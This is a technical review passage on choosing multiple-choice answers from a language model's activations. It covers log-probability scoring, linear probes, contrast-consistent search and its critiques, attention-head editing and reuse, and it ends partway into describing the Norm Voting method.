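# Choosing answers to multiple-choice questions from a language model's activations

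## How language models answer multiple-choice questions

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. People usually get an answer from such a model by letting it write one. A multiple-choice question already supplies the candidate answers, so they only need to be ranked. Benchmarks usually rank them by the model's output probabilities. Another way is to rank them by something measured in the model's activations, also called hidden states, which are the vectors of numbers it computes between the question and those probabilities.

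Measuring activations takes more work than reading the model's output. Researchers need access to the model's weights and must choose where in the network to measure. Most methods also require labelled examples, which are questions with known answers. Researchers do this work because, on some questions, a simple calculation on the activations picks out the correct option when the model's output does not. How often this happens and how much it improves accuracy depend a good deal on how the model computes its output and how researchers score the answers.

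### From a question to a probability

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for evaluating language models, illustrates multiple-choice testing with a school science question about which material makes up most of Earth's core. The options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz, and the correct answer is iron.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes their parts in full. Software first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then looks up a vector for each token. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, a size many of these experiments use, each vector has 4,096 numbers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that this model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 32 layers.

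That initial vector is the start of the token's residual stream, a running vector to which every layer adds its output. Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a feed-forward network. If $x_i^{l-1}$ is the residual stream at token $i$ before layer $l$, the layer computes

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_h \text{head}_i^{l,h}, \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x_i^{\text{mid}}).$$

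The feed-forward network works on each token separately. Only the attention heads move information from one token to another. Each head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices, which gives every token a query, a key and a value (128 numbers each in Llama 3 8B, with 32 heads per layer). To update token $i$, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token $j$ up to and including $i$, scales it, and converts the results into weights that sum to 1. Its output is the weighted sum of the values:

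$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j.$$

Here $d_h$ is the length of the query. Another learned matrix maps $o_i$ back to 4,096 numbers, and the layer adds the result to the stream. If the query at the last token of the prompt has a large dot product with the key at the end of the line "B. iron" and small ones with all other keys, nearly all the weight falls on that token, and the head's output is almost a copy of the value there. Most recent models rotate queries and keys according to the token's position before taking the dot product, so the weights also depend on how far apart two tokens are.

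Every part of the network only adds to the residual stream, so the state after any layer is the initial vector plus the sum of all head and feed-forward outputs so far. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) concludes that the stream is the only channel through which the parts pass information across layers and tokens. If the model's computation identifies iron as the answer, some trace of that result must pass through the stream for the result to affect the output.

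The order of the tokens limits where that trace can be. A head at token $i$ cannot attend to later tokens, so the activations at "basalt" cannot depend on the three options below it, while the activations at the end of the prompt can depend on all of it. *Listening to the Wise Few* (Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2024) therefore represents each option by the line break after it, because that is the first token after the whole option.

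After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's residual stream by an unembedding matrix. This gives one number, a logit, for each of the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives a probability distribution over the next token.

### Two ways to pose the question

In letter prompting, the prompt contains the question and the four labelled options, and ends in "Answer:". The model's answer is the label with the highest probability as the next token. If the model gives A 0.11, B 0.30, C 0.41 and D 0.08, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens, its answer is C, magma, which is wrong. This method needs only one run of the model. Most tokenisers treat a letter at the start of a line as a different token from the same letter after a space, so Gu and colleagues put a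 space before each label in the list to make it the same token as the answer letter.

In separate scoring, each option goes after the question in its own input, and nothing in that input mentions the alternatives. The standard score is the option's log-probability. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all that came before, so its log-probability is a sum:

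$$\log P(a \mid q) = \sum_{t} \log P(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}).$$

In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe how their widely used evaluation software chooses an answer. The software appends each option to the question and runs the model once on the result, which is enough because a transformer predicts the next token at every position in the same run. It adds up the log probabilities the model assigned to the option's tokens and selects the option with the largest total.

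The sum puts long options at a disadvantage, since each further token can only lower it. Take a question with options of unequal length, such as what causes the seasons on Earth, and let the model give the six tokens of "the tilt of Earth's axis" log-probabilities of −1.9, −2.8, −0.2, −1.2, −0.1 and −1.0. With invented figures for the other options as well:

| Option | Tokens | Sum of log-probabilities | Sum divided by tokens |
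|---|---|---|---|
| the tilt of Earth's axis (correct) | 6 | −7.2 | −1.2 |
| its distance from the Sun | 5 | −8.0 | −1.6 |
| ocean tides | 2 | −6.4 | −3.2 |
| clouds | 1 | −4.5 | −4.5 |

Summing the log-probabilities of each option's tokens ranks "clouds" first and the correct option third, while dividing each sum by the option's length ranks the correct option first and "clouds" last. Division introduces its own bias, because once the model has processed "the tilt of Earth", the tokens that complete the phrase are easy to predict and raise the average whether or not the phrase answers the question. Another correction subtracts the log-probability that the option has after the bare word "Answer:", with no question before it, so the score measures only how much the question changes the option's log-probability.

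None of these corrections is best on every benchmark. Gu and colleagues compared four variants on 15 models and found that, for every model, dividing by the number of characters was best on HellaSwag and subtracting the question-free log-probability was best on OpenBookQA. The choice of correction can matter more than many proposed improvements. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) reports that GPT-3 scored 35.0% on OpenBookQA with the plain sum, 46.8% after dividing by length and 57.4% with the question-free correction. An activation-based method reported to beat log-probability scoring by 15 points may therefore have beaten only its weakest form.

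Letter prompting needs no such correction, and it lets the model compare the options directly. It also works with options like "none of the above", which make no sense when scored separately. However, the model has to connect each option with its label. When Robinson and colleagues reordered three foods in a question, GPT-3 gave A the highest probability both when it stood for pizza and when it stood for French beans. Small models handle the format especially badly. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) still recommend separate scoring for models of 2 billion parameters, with letter prompting becoming more useful from about 7 billion up. They also describe a hybrid that lists all the options without labels and then scores the full text of each. For models trained to follow instructions, current practice has partly moved away from output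 probabilities. *Global PIQA* (2025) has these models write out an answer of up to 2,048 tokens and keeps log-probability scoring for models without that training.

### Not knowing, and knowing without expressing

A model can rank a wrong option highest because it has no usable information about the answer, or because the information is in its activations but doesn't determine the output. The second problem can occur in both formats. In letter prompting, a preference for the label A can outweigh whatever the model has computed about the options. In separate scoring, as Robinson and colleagues point out, a text's probability reflects both how likely it is as an answer and how likely it is as a piece of language. A common phrase, such as a popular misconception, can therefore beat an unusual one that is true.

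*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes a gap between "knowing" and "telling". *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025) uses the term "knowledge-prediction gap" for the difference between the answer that can be read from a model's activations and the answer the model gives. In the second paper, "knowledge" means only that a simple classifier applied to the activations finds the correct option.

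Reading a model's activations can correct a wrong answer only if the activations contain the right one in readable form. Suppose a model's output is right on 60 of 100 questions, and this is true for 15 of the 40 wrong answers. A perfect reading method would raise the score to 75. A real method will also get wrong some of the 60 questions that the output got right. If it corrects 12 errors and introduces 5, the score rises by 7 points.

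### Linear probes

The most common instrument for such a reading is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on activations to predict some property, in this case whether an answer is correct. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, write it as

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot x + b),$$

where $x$ is the activation vector, $w$ a vector of weights of the same length, $b$ a constant and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To train the probe, one runs the model on labelled examples, stores the activations, and fits $w$ and $b$ so that $\hat{y}$ comes out high for correct answers and low for incorrect ones. The language model itself does not change.

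Researchers keep probes linear so that the probe itself has little capacity to work out the answer. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) notes that simplicity makes this less likely but does not rule it out. This caution is reasonable because a probe on one layer of Llama 3 8B has 4,097 adjustable numbers, often more than there are labelled examples, and can pick up on anything that distinguishes correct from incorrect answers, including their style. At a minimum, probes need to be tested on questions that were not used to train them. Because the options for a question resemble each other, Wong and colleagues also keep all of them together in either the training data or the test data.

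One has to choose which token to take the activations from. With separate scoring, the usual choice is the last token of the question plus answer, because the activations there can reflect the whole answer. Li and colleagues use the outputs of individual attention heads at this token, before they are mapped back to the residual stream. With letter prompting, one can use the end of each option or the last token of the prompt, just before the model would produce a letter. Park and colleagues use the last token of the prompt and train a probe with one output per option, so a single vector yields scores for all four options.

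Activations at the end of the prompt also differ the most between versions of a model. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares models before and after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. For judgments about who wrote a text, probes trained on one version worked on the other at the tokens of the text, but only partially at the position where the answer forms. A probe that reads the last token may therefore need retraining after a model update, even if the model's representation of the text hasn't changed.

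Researchers also have to choose a layer. Early layers tend to work poorly, and the best later layer varies between models. Researchers usually try several and keep the one that does best on a validation set, a portion of the labelled examples set aside for this. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, for example, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) try seven depths between 60% and 90% of the network and use a fifth of their held-out questions to pick one. Picking the layer on the test questions would inflate the result, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how well that layer works.

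### Choosing is harder than telling two answers apart

A probe that classifies each answer as true or false needs a further rule to choose one option. The natural rule is the argmax, which takes the option with the highest score. Suppose the correct answer is iron, and the probe gives basalt 0.31, iron 0.62, magma 0.71 and quartz 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5, it accepts both iron and magma, so it classifies three of the four answers correctly, but the argmax picks magma, which is wrong. If the scores are instead 0.04, 0.11, 0.07 and 0.02, the probe rejects every option and again classifies three of the four correctly, but the argmax picks iron. Classification accuracy is 75% in both cases, while selection accuracy, the share of questions on which the top-scoring option is the correct one, is 0% in the first case and 100% in the second.

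One can also train a probe on pairs of answers from the start. The ranking probe in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares two answers A and B to the same question with the score $w \cdot (h_A - h_B)$, where $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations for the two answers. The subtraction removes whatever the two vectors have in common, including much of what they encode about the question, and leaves the difference between the answers.

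However, accuracy is higher on pairs of answers than on whole questions, because a correct answer must beat every wrong answer to be selected. If it beats each of four wrong answers with probability 0.9, and the comparisons are independent, it beats all four with probability $0.9^4 = 0.656$. A pairwise accuracy of 90% then gives a selection accuracy of 66%, or 73% with three wrong answers.

Independence is a pessimistic assumption here, because all the comparisons involve the same correct answer. When its score happens to be low it tends to lose several of them at once, and the losses bunch up in fewer questions. Psychologists have a formula for this situation, which *Does stochastic resonance improve performance for individuals with higher autism-spectrum quotient?*, a study of perception, gives as

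$$P_c = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \Phi(x)^{M-1}\, \phi(x-s)\, dx$$

for $M$ options, where $\phi$ is the normal density, $\Phi$ its cumulative form and $s$ the average lead of the correct option in units of the noise. A pairwise accuracy of 0.9 corresponds to $s \approx 1.81$. The formula then gives about 74% for five options and 78% for four, which is still well short of 90%.

Many papers report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) explains that this is the same quantity as pairwise accuracy. But the pairs usually come from the whole dataset, so the two answers in a pair often belong to different questions, and AUROC can make a method look better or worse at choosing answers than it is. For example, suppose one question has a correct answer at 0.9 and wrong ones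 at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and another has a correct answer at 0.5 and wrong ones at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Picking the highest-scoring answer to each question gets both right, but the AUROC is 0.75 because the correct answer to the second question scores below every wrong answer to the first.

The opposite error arises when some questions have a larger share of correct answers than others, as happens with answers that a model has written itself. Suppose that 90% of the answers to easy questions are correct and 10% of those to hard ones, with equally many answers of each kind. A score of 1 for every answer to an easy question and 0 for every answer to a hard one then has an AUROC of 0.90. It is useless for choosing, since all the candidates for a given question tie. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) proves the general version: a score that depends on the question alone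 selects no better than a random draw among its answers. (If every question has exactly one correct option out of four, such a score gets an AUROC of 0.5, and the problem disappears.)

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested a language model as a judge of four candidate responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but only 0.27 within a prompt. Choosing responses by these scores captured 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would bring. Because scores can do well overall but poorly within a prompt, Wong and colleagues report selection accuracy as well as AUROC.

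### The datasets

Five benchmarks recur in the experiments. TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, written so that people with common misconceptions would get them wrong. Each question comes with several true and false answers, and the MC1 format keeps one true answer and a varying number of false ones. TruthfulQA is the most popular test for activation-based methods, but its flaws make gains harder to interpret than on the other four benchmarks.

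ARC consists of grade-school science questions, nearly all with four options. Its Challenge part includes only questions that simple methods based on retrieval and word co-occurrence failed to answer. MMLU has about 14,000 four-option test questions across 57 subjects in the sciences, humanities and social sciences. Biderman and colleagues found that the prompt format alone can change a model's score by more than 20 points on ARC's Challenge part and by about 10 on MMLU.

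Each HellaSwag question gives the beginning of a short description of events and four possible continuations, one of which is real. GSM8K is a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems that normally call for a written solution and a number. Park and colleagues use it with four options. A model that has to pick one immediately must do so without writing out the steps it would normally rely on.

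## Early linear probes, with and without labels

Research on choosing answers from activations grew largely out of two experiments from 2022 and 2023. In both, researchers trained linear probes to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, one group with no labelled examples and the other with thousands. The models are weak by current standards, but the problems in interpreting the results remain.

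### Training a probe without labels

A probe trained on labelled examples learns from what people believe to be correct, which is a problem when people are mistaken or nobody knows the answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for training a probe on unlabelled questions. CCS looks for a direction in the activations that respects negation, meaning that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to the same question.

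For each question $q_i$, such as "Are cats mammals?", they write two texts. One, $x_i^+$, ends in "Yes" and the other, $x_i^-$, ends in "No". They run the model on both and store the activations at the last token, $\phi(x_i^+)$ and $\phi(x_i^-)$. These two vectors differ because the texts end in different words, and also because one text is true and the other false. To remove the effect of the words, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector, and the average "No" vector from every "No" vector:

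$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-.$$

(They also rescale the vectors, which matters less.) A linear probe then gives each vector a score $p$, meant as the probability that the text is true. Without labels, something else has to determine the probe's weights, and here it is a loss with two terms:

$$L = \big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2.$$

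The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, the confidence loss, is small when at least one of them is close to 0. Suppose the probe gives 0.8 to "Yes" and 0.3 to "No". The consistency loss is $(0.8 - 0.7)^2 = 0.01$ and the confidence loss is $0.3^2 = 0.09$, for a total of 0.10. A probe that gave 0.5 to everything would have a consistency loss of zero but a confidence loss of 0.25. The confidence loss isn't enough on its own, because a probe could make it zero by giving 0 to everything.

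Training minimises the average loss over all pairs. Burns and colleagues do this from ten random starting points and keep the probe with the lowest loss. To answer a question, they average the two estimates that the answer is yes:

$$\tilde p(q_i) = \tfrac12\big[p(x_i^+) + 1 - p(x_i^-)\big].$$

In the example the average is 0.75, so the answer is yes. The average exceeds 0.5 exactly when the "Yes" text has the higher score, so the rule picks whichever of the two options scores higher.

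The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means true. A probe that gives high values to false texts and low values to true ones can be just as consistent. Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test set and kept the more accurate one. This uses labels, but with 400 test questions it adds about 2 percentage points to the accuracy of a probe that is guessing and practically nothing to that of an accurate one. They also suggest identifying the false end without labels by joining two statements from opposite ends with "and". One of the two must be false, so the combined statement should land at the false end.

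### The gain over the model's own answers

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, yes/no questions and short stories with two possible endings. Several are multiple-choice tasks with exactly two options, where the two texts end either in different options or in "choice 1" and "choice 2". AG News has four topics and DBpedia has fourteen, but the researchers kept only the correct topic and one wrong topic drawn at random. Random guessing therefore gets 50% on every dataset, and the experiment didn't test how well CCS chooses among more than two options.

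They compared CCS with zero-shot answers, where the model sees no examples and its answer is the option with the highest average log-probability per token. They also used a calibrated version of these answers, which shifts the cut-off so that each of the two options is chosen half the time. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over datasets and prompts.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Probe trained with labels |
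|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

Across five models, the average gain is 4 points over calibrated answers and 8.4 points over uncalibrated ones, which scored 62.8%. The average leaves out a sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Calibration, which gives the model's output a better cut-off, therefore removes about half of the advantage. Most of the remaining gain comes from T5, and the average across the other four models is just under 2 points.

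Burns and colleagues also tried to make the models answer wrongly by starting the prompt with absurd question-and-answer pairs, such as one that puts the 1992 Olympics on the moon. Only UnifiedQA was much affected. Its zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%, which suggests that the activations held information missing from the output. Results were similar when the added answers were correct, so the unusual text may have disrupted the output more than the falsehoods did. CCS held up on the activations of UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the question, but its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5% on those of the decoder, which produces the answer.

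In the Stanford student project *Adapting the Contrast-Consistent Search Method to Multiclass Classification*, Zancaneli, Hernández and Pfeffer extended the method to four options. They wrote one text per option, trained the probe so that the four probabilities add up to 1, and chose the option with the highest probability. Their abstract reports an accuracy of 0.436 on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions from English exams in China, but their results tables give that score for a classifier trained with labels. The best score without labels is 0.362, compared with 0.25 for guessing.

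Even 0.362 is probably an overestimate, because it is the best score from many settings. With 15 random starting points instead of 25, the score was 0.264. In an earlier round, going from 1,000 examples to 5,000 lowered the score from 0.320 to 0.276. The project therefore offers little evidence that CCS works with four options. It doesn't rule that out, because, as the students point out, the models were small and the questions were hard for them.

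### Other features satisfy the same loss

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would be consistent under negation. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that a probe for any other yes/no property of the questions can reach as low a loss as a probe for truth.

The proof takes any property $h(q)$ that is either 0 or 1, such as whether the question has an even number of words, and defines a probe with $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$. The two values always add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is zero too. This probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to every question is $h(q)$. In the example, it answers yes whenever the number of words is even.

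A second theorem covers probes that are less than perfectly confident. For any trained probe and any set of questions, replacing $p$ with $1-p$ for both texts of each question in the set leaves the consistency loss unchanged, because only the sign of the quantity being squared changes. The original confidence loss rewards values near 0 but not values near 1, so Farquhar and colleagues first make it symmetric, and then the replacement doesn't change it either. Choosing which questions to flip can therefore produce any pattern of answers at the same loss.

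These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. A linear probe can only use information that is linearly readable from the activations, and the number of words in the question may not be. Experiments are therefore needed to determine what CCS finds in practice.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The task was to classify each review as positive or negative, and CCS did well on the normal prompts. They then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting point, now separated banana prompts from shed prompts with 100% accuracy.

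Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, offer an explanation for why this happens even though both texts of a pair end in the same added word and the probe works on the contrast between them. They suggest that models also represent combinations of features. Suppose a direction has the value +1 for "positive. Banana" and "negative. Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. Along this direction, the "positive" text minus the "negative" text gives +2 for every banana review and −2 for every shed review. The "positive" texts average 0 over all reviews, as do the "negative" texts, so subtracting each group's average changes nothing. The result is a perfectly consistent and confident feature that depends only on the added word.

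No real dataset ends its questions with "banana" or "shed", but many prompts contain somebody's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also inserted "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random, and the probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion. The researchers note that the probes may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the text, so the result doesn't show that they had found a representation of Alice's beliefs.

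The choice of prompt made a difference even without a planted distraction. On TruthfulQA, CCS did poorly on Chinchilla with a plain prompt and better after an instruction to interpret each question literally. If the probe were reading a stable record of which answers are true, this instruction shouldn't matter much. (One could reply that the instruction changes what the model computes about the answers, and not only what the probe picks up.)

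### Repairs and later tests

Laurito and colleagues propose a fix based on their explanation. They average the vectors of the two texts in each pair, which cancels most of what distinguishes the texts, including which one is true. A clustering algorithm then sorts the averages into groups, ideally one for banana and one for shed, and the researchers subtract the mean "positive" and "negative" vectors within each group separately. In the example above, every "positive. Banana" vector has the value +1 along the troublesome direction, so subtracting the group's mean leaves 0. On the reviews with added words, this raised the accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 0.53 to 0.77. A probe trained with labels reached 0.94, so the vectors already contained the information about the reviews. The fix does not separate what the model represents as true from what it represents as some character's opinion,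 and the researchers don't claim that it does.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the two terms of the CCS loss separately. On statements about cities, with activations from Llama 2 7B, CCS was 99% accurate with both terms, 98% with only the confidence loss, and 70% with only the consistency loss. They found that the confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. This term is usually explained as a way to stop the probe from answering 0.5 to everything, but when they ruled out that solution in other ways, accuracy with only the consistency loss stayed low.

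This explains the banana result and undercuts the original motivation for CCS. The direction CCS finds depends mostly on which features are prominent, rather than on the negation rule, which was supposed to single out truth. Burns and colleagues' own results support this. They also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which has no consistency rule and takes the direction along which the differences between paired texts vary most. PCA scored 70.1% on average, against 71.2% for CCS.

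Schouten and Bloem propose looking for directions along which the two vectors of a pair nearly cancel when added, relative to how much the activations vary along that direction. This problem has an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on a random starting point. One can also tell from the eigenvalues whether one direction stands out or several fit about equally well. On the datasets where CCS was unreliable, no single direction stood out. This is a useful warning sign, but deciding which of the competing directions is truth still requires some other method.

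The problem has persisted in newer models and methods. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one correct and one incorrect. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. More prominent distracting features seem to cause larger losses.

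They also used a set of political statements with labels for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, all the methods except a combination of many PCA directions still gave answers that matched its political leaning better than its accuracy. Combining probes in this way, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, helped in only some tests. Some of the methods they tested use the model's output probabilities, so the weakness isn't specific to activations. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) shows the same limit for another output-based method, which did no better than guessing in a test where the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun.

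For choosing answers on ordinary benchmarks, labels therefore seem worth using when they exist. In the original experiment, the probe trained with labels was 12.5 points more accurate than CCS. Labels also specify which feature the probe should detect.

### One probe for every attention head

Li and colleagues used labels from TruthfulQA. Its questions come with an average of 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers, which gave them 5,918 question-answer pairs. They ran LLaMA-7B on each pair and stored the output of every attention head at the last token. The model has 1,024 heads, each with an output of 128 numbers. They trained a linear probe for each head on a random four fifths of the pairs and measured its accuracy on the rest.

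Many heads were no better than chance. A probe on the best one, head 18 in layer 14, classified 83.3% of the pairs correctly. Picking the highest of 1,024 noisy accuracies inflates this figure slightly, but its standard error is only about 1 point because the validation set has nearly 1,200 pairs. A single probe on the outputs of all heads reached 84.4%, so one head carries nearly as much linearly readable information about these labels as all the heads combined. Later methods that select a few good heads and ignore the others are based on results like this.

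Li and colleagues contrasted the probes' accuracy with the accuracy of the model's own answers and reported a gap of 40 percentage points. This became a much-repeated piece of evidence that models "know" more than they "tell". It is hard to say where the number comes from. Their tables give LLaMA-7B 31.6% for the truth of its written answers and 25.7% for multiple choice, so the gap to the best head would be 52 or 58 points. More importantly, the three percentages measure different tasks:

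| Task | Result | What a trivial strategy would get |
|---|---|---|
| Probe: label one given answer as true or false | 83.3% | 56%, by labelling every answer false |
| Writing: produce an answer that a judge model marks as true | 31.6% | up to 100%, by always writing "I have no comment" |
| Multiple choice: rank the true answer above all the false ones | 25.7% | a little over 20%, by guessing |

Li and colleagues give 50% as the chance level for the probe. False answers are more common, so the better baseline is the 56% accuracy that comes from always guessing "false". The best head's accuracy is 27 points above that baseline, compared with 33 points above 50%.

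They split the question-answer pairs at random, without keeping the answers to one question together, which may also have helped the probes. Each question has about seven answers, so practically every answer in the validation set has others from the same question in the training set. The true answers to a question are often rewordings of one another, so a probe can do well by matching them to similar answers it was trained on. This is more of a worry for the probe on all heads, which has 131,072 inputs and only about 4,700 training pairs, than for a probe on a single head, whose 128 weights can't store much about thousands of pairs. Wong and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping all options for a question on the same side of the split.

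We can roughly estimate how much of the gap would remain in a fair comparison by assuming that the probe's scores for true and false answers follow normal distributions with the same spread. An accuracy of 83.3% then means that the two averages are about 1.9 standard deviations apart. Given one true and four false answers, the probe would choose the true one about 77% of the time, which is lower than 83.3% but still far above 25.7%. This estimate also assumes that the validation accuracy is reliable and that answers to the same question are as easy to separate as answers to different ones. Either assumption could be wrong by a wide margin. Still, the mismatch between the tasks doesn't seem large enough to explain the whole gap. A proper test would use the probe to choose an answer to each question and compare the result with the model's multiple-choice score, but Li and colleagues used their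 probes for something else.

### Reading the heads and editing them

Their aim was to change what the model writes. They took the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 of them in their preferred setting, and computed for each the direction from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones. While the model ran, they added a multiple of this direction to the head's output at every new token:

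$$o' = o + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta.$$

Here $\theta$ is the direction, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it, and $\alpha$ the strength of the edit. The directions were estimated on one half of the questions and tested on the other, and then the halves were swapped.

The share of written answers that the judge model marked as true rose from 31.6% to 45.1%. Some of this increase could come from the model declining to answer, which it did more often as the edits grew stronger. But the score that also requires answers to be informative rose from 30.5% to 42.3%, so declined answers can't explain all of it.

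Multiple-choice accuracy, however, rose only from 25.7% to 28.8%, a gain of about 25 of the 817 questions. When the researchers used just 5% of the questions to find the directions, accuracy rose to 25.9%. Putting those questions into the prompt as examples, without editing, raised it to 32.5%, and adding editing did not raise it further.

Although the probes on these heads are accurate, editing the heads helps little in choosing an answer, probably because the edit adds the same vector to every option. Suppose a probe with weights $w$ gives three options the scores 1.2, 0.4 and −0.3. Adding a vector $v$ to the activations raises each score by $w \cdot v$, so the order stays the same, as do the differences between scores, which contain the information about which option is correct. The edit can change the ranking only indirectly, through its effect on later layers. When the model writes its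 own answer, it has no fixed list of options, and a general push towards the kind of text that is true in TruthfulQA can change what it writes.

Reading uses the differences directly. We therefore can't infer much from the gain from editing, whether small or large, about how well reading the same heads would work. Reading and editing are easy to confuse because both start from the same probes and papers often present them together.

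### Whether the same heads work in later versions

Finding good heads takes labelled examples and many runs of the model. It would be convenient to do this once for a base model and reuse the heads in every model built from it.

In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) test this with a method close to that of Li and colleagues. Each input consists of a context (a text or an image), a question and an answer that is either faithful to the context or made up. They train one probe per head to tell the two kinds of answer apart and use its validation accuracy as the head's score. They check whether heads that score well in one model also score well in another.

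Scores from models in the same family are mostly correlated. The researchers compared Vicuna-7B with LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, two models that add image processing to it, and made similar comparisons in the Qwen2.5 family. When they used comparable data for both models, the correlations ranged from about 0.77 to 0.98. When they used different datasets for the base model and its descendants, the correlations in the Vicuna family fell to between 0.51 and 0.64. Between Vicuna-7B and the unrelated Mistral-7B, the correlations were only 0.04 to 0.08.

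The likely reason is that further training changes the heads very little. By the researchers' measure, the average difference between the attention weights of Vicuna-7B and those of its descendants is about 0.03, compared with 1.01 between Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. They add that the changes are concentrated in early layers, while 16 of the 20 best heads in LLaVA-1.5 are in layers 10 to 31. This second point is weak, because those layers contain 69% of all the heads.

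The near-zero correlation with Mistral-7B is also less informative than it looks. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason for head 18 in one model to correspond to head 18 in a separately trained model. Mistral-7B may well have heads with the same function in other positions.

A list of good heads from a base model is a sensible starting point for choosing answers from the activations of its descendants. The drop from at least 0.77 to between 0.51 and 0.64 suggests that the choice of dataset affects the list more than further training does. However, Choi and colleagues measured whether answers agree with a given context, and the heads that are good for this may not be the ones that separate true answers from popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA. Their correlations also compare the accuracy of new probes trained on each head in each model. A head can stay informative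 while the direction that separates correct from incorrect answers changes, in which case one could reuse the list of heads but would have to retrain the probes.

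## Voting by attention-head norms

The output of a single attention head can separate true answers from false ones fairly well, but Li and colleagues used this mainly to change what the model writes. Norm Voting, or *NoVo* (Ho, Liang and colleagues, 2025), uses attention heads to choose an answer. It reduces each head's output to one number, its length, and takes a vote among the heads whose lengths best track the correct answer. It requires no trained probe. On TruthfulQA, it raised the accuracy of four 7-billion-parameter models by 24 to 41 points over log-probability scoring. On other datasets, the change ranged from a gain of 36 points to a loss of 12.

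### The procedure

NoVo runs each option separately after the question. At the last token of each input, every head $h$ in every layer $l$ has an output vector $o^{l,h}$, which in these models has 128 numbers. The method takes its L2 norm before the model maps the vector back to the residual stream:

$$T^{l,h} = \lVert o^{l,h}_{\text{last}} \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k \big(o^{l,h}_{\text{last},k}\big)^2}.$$

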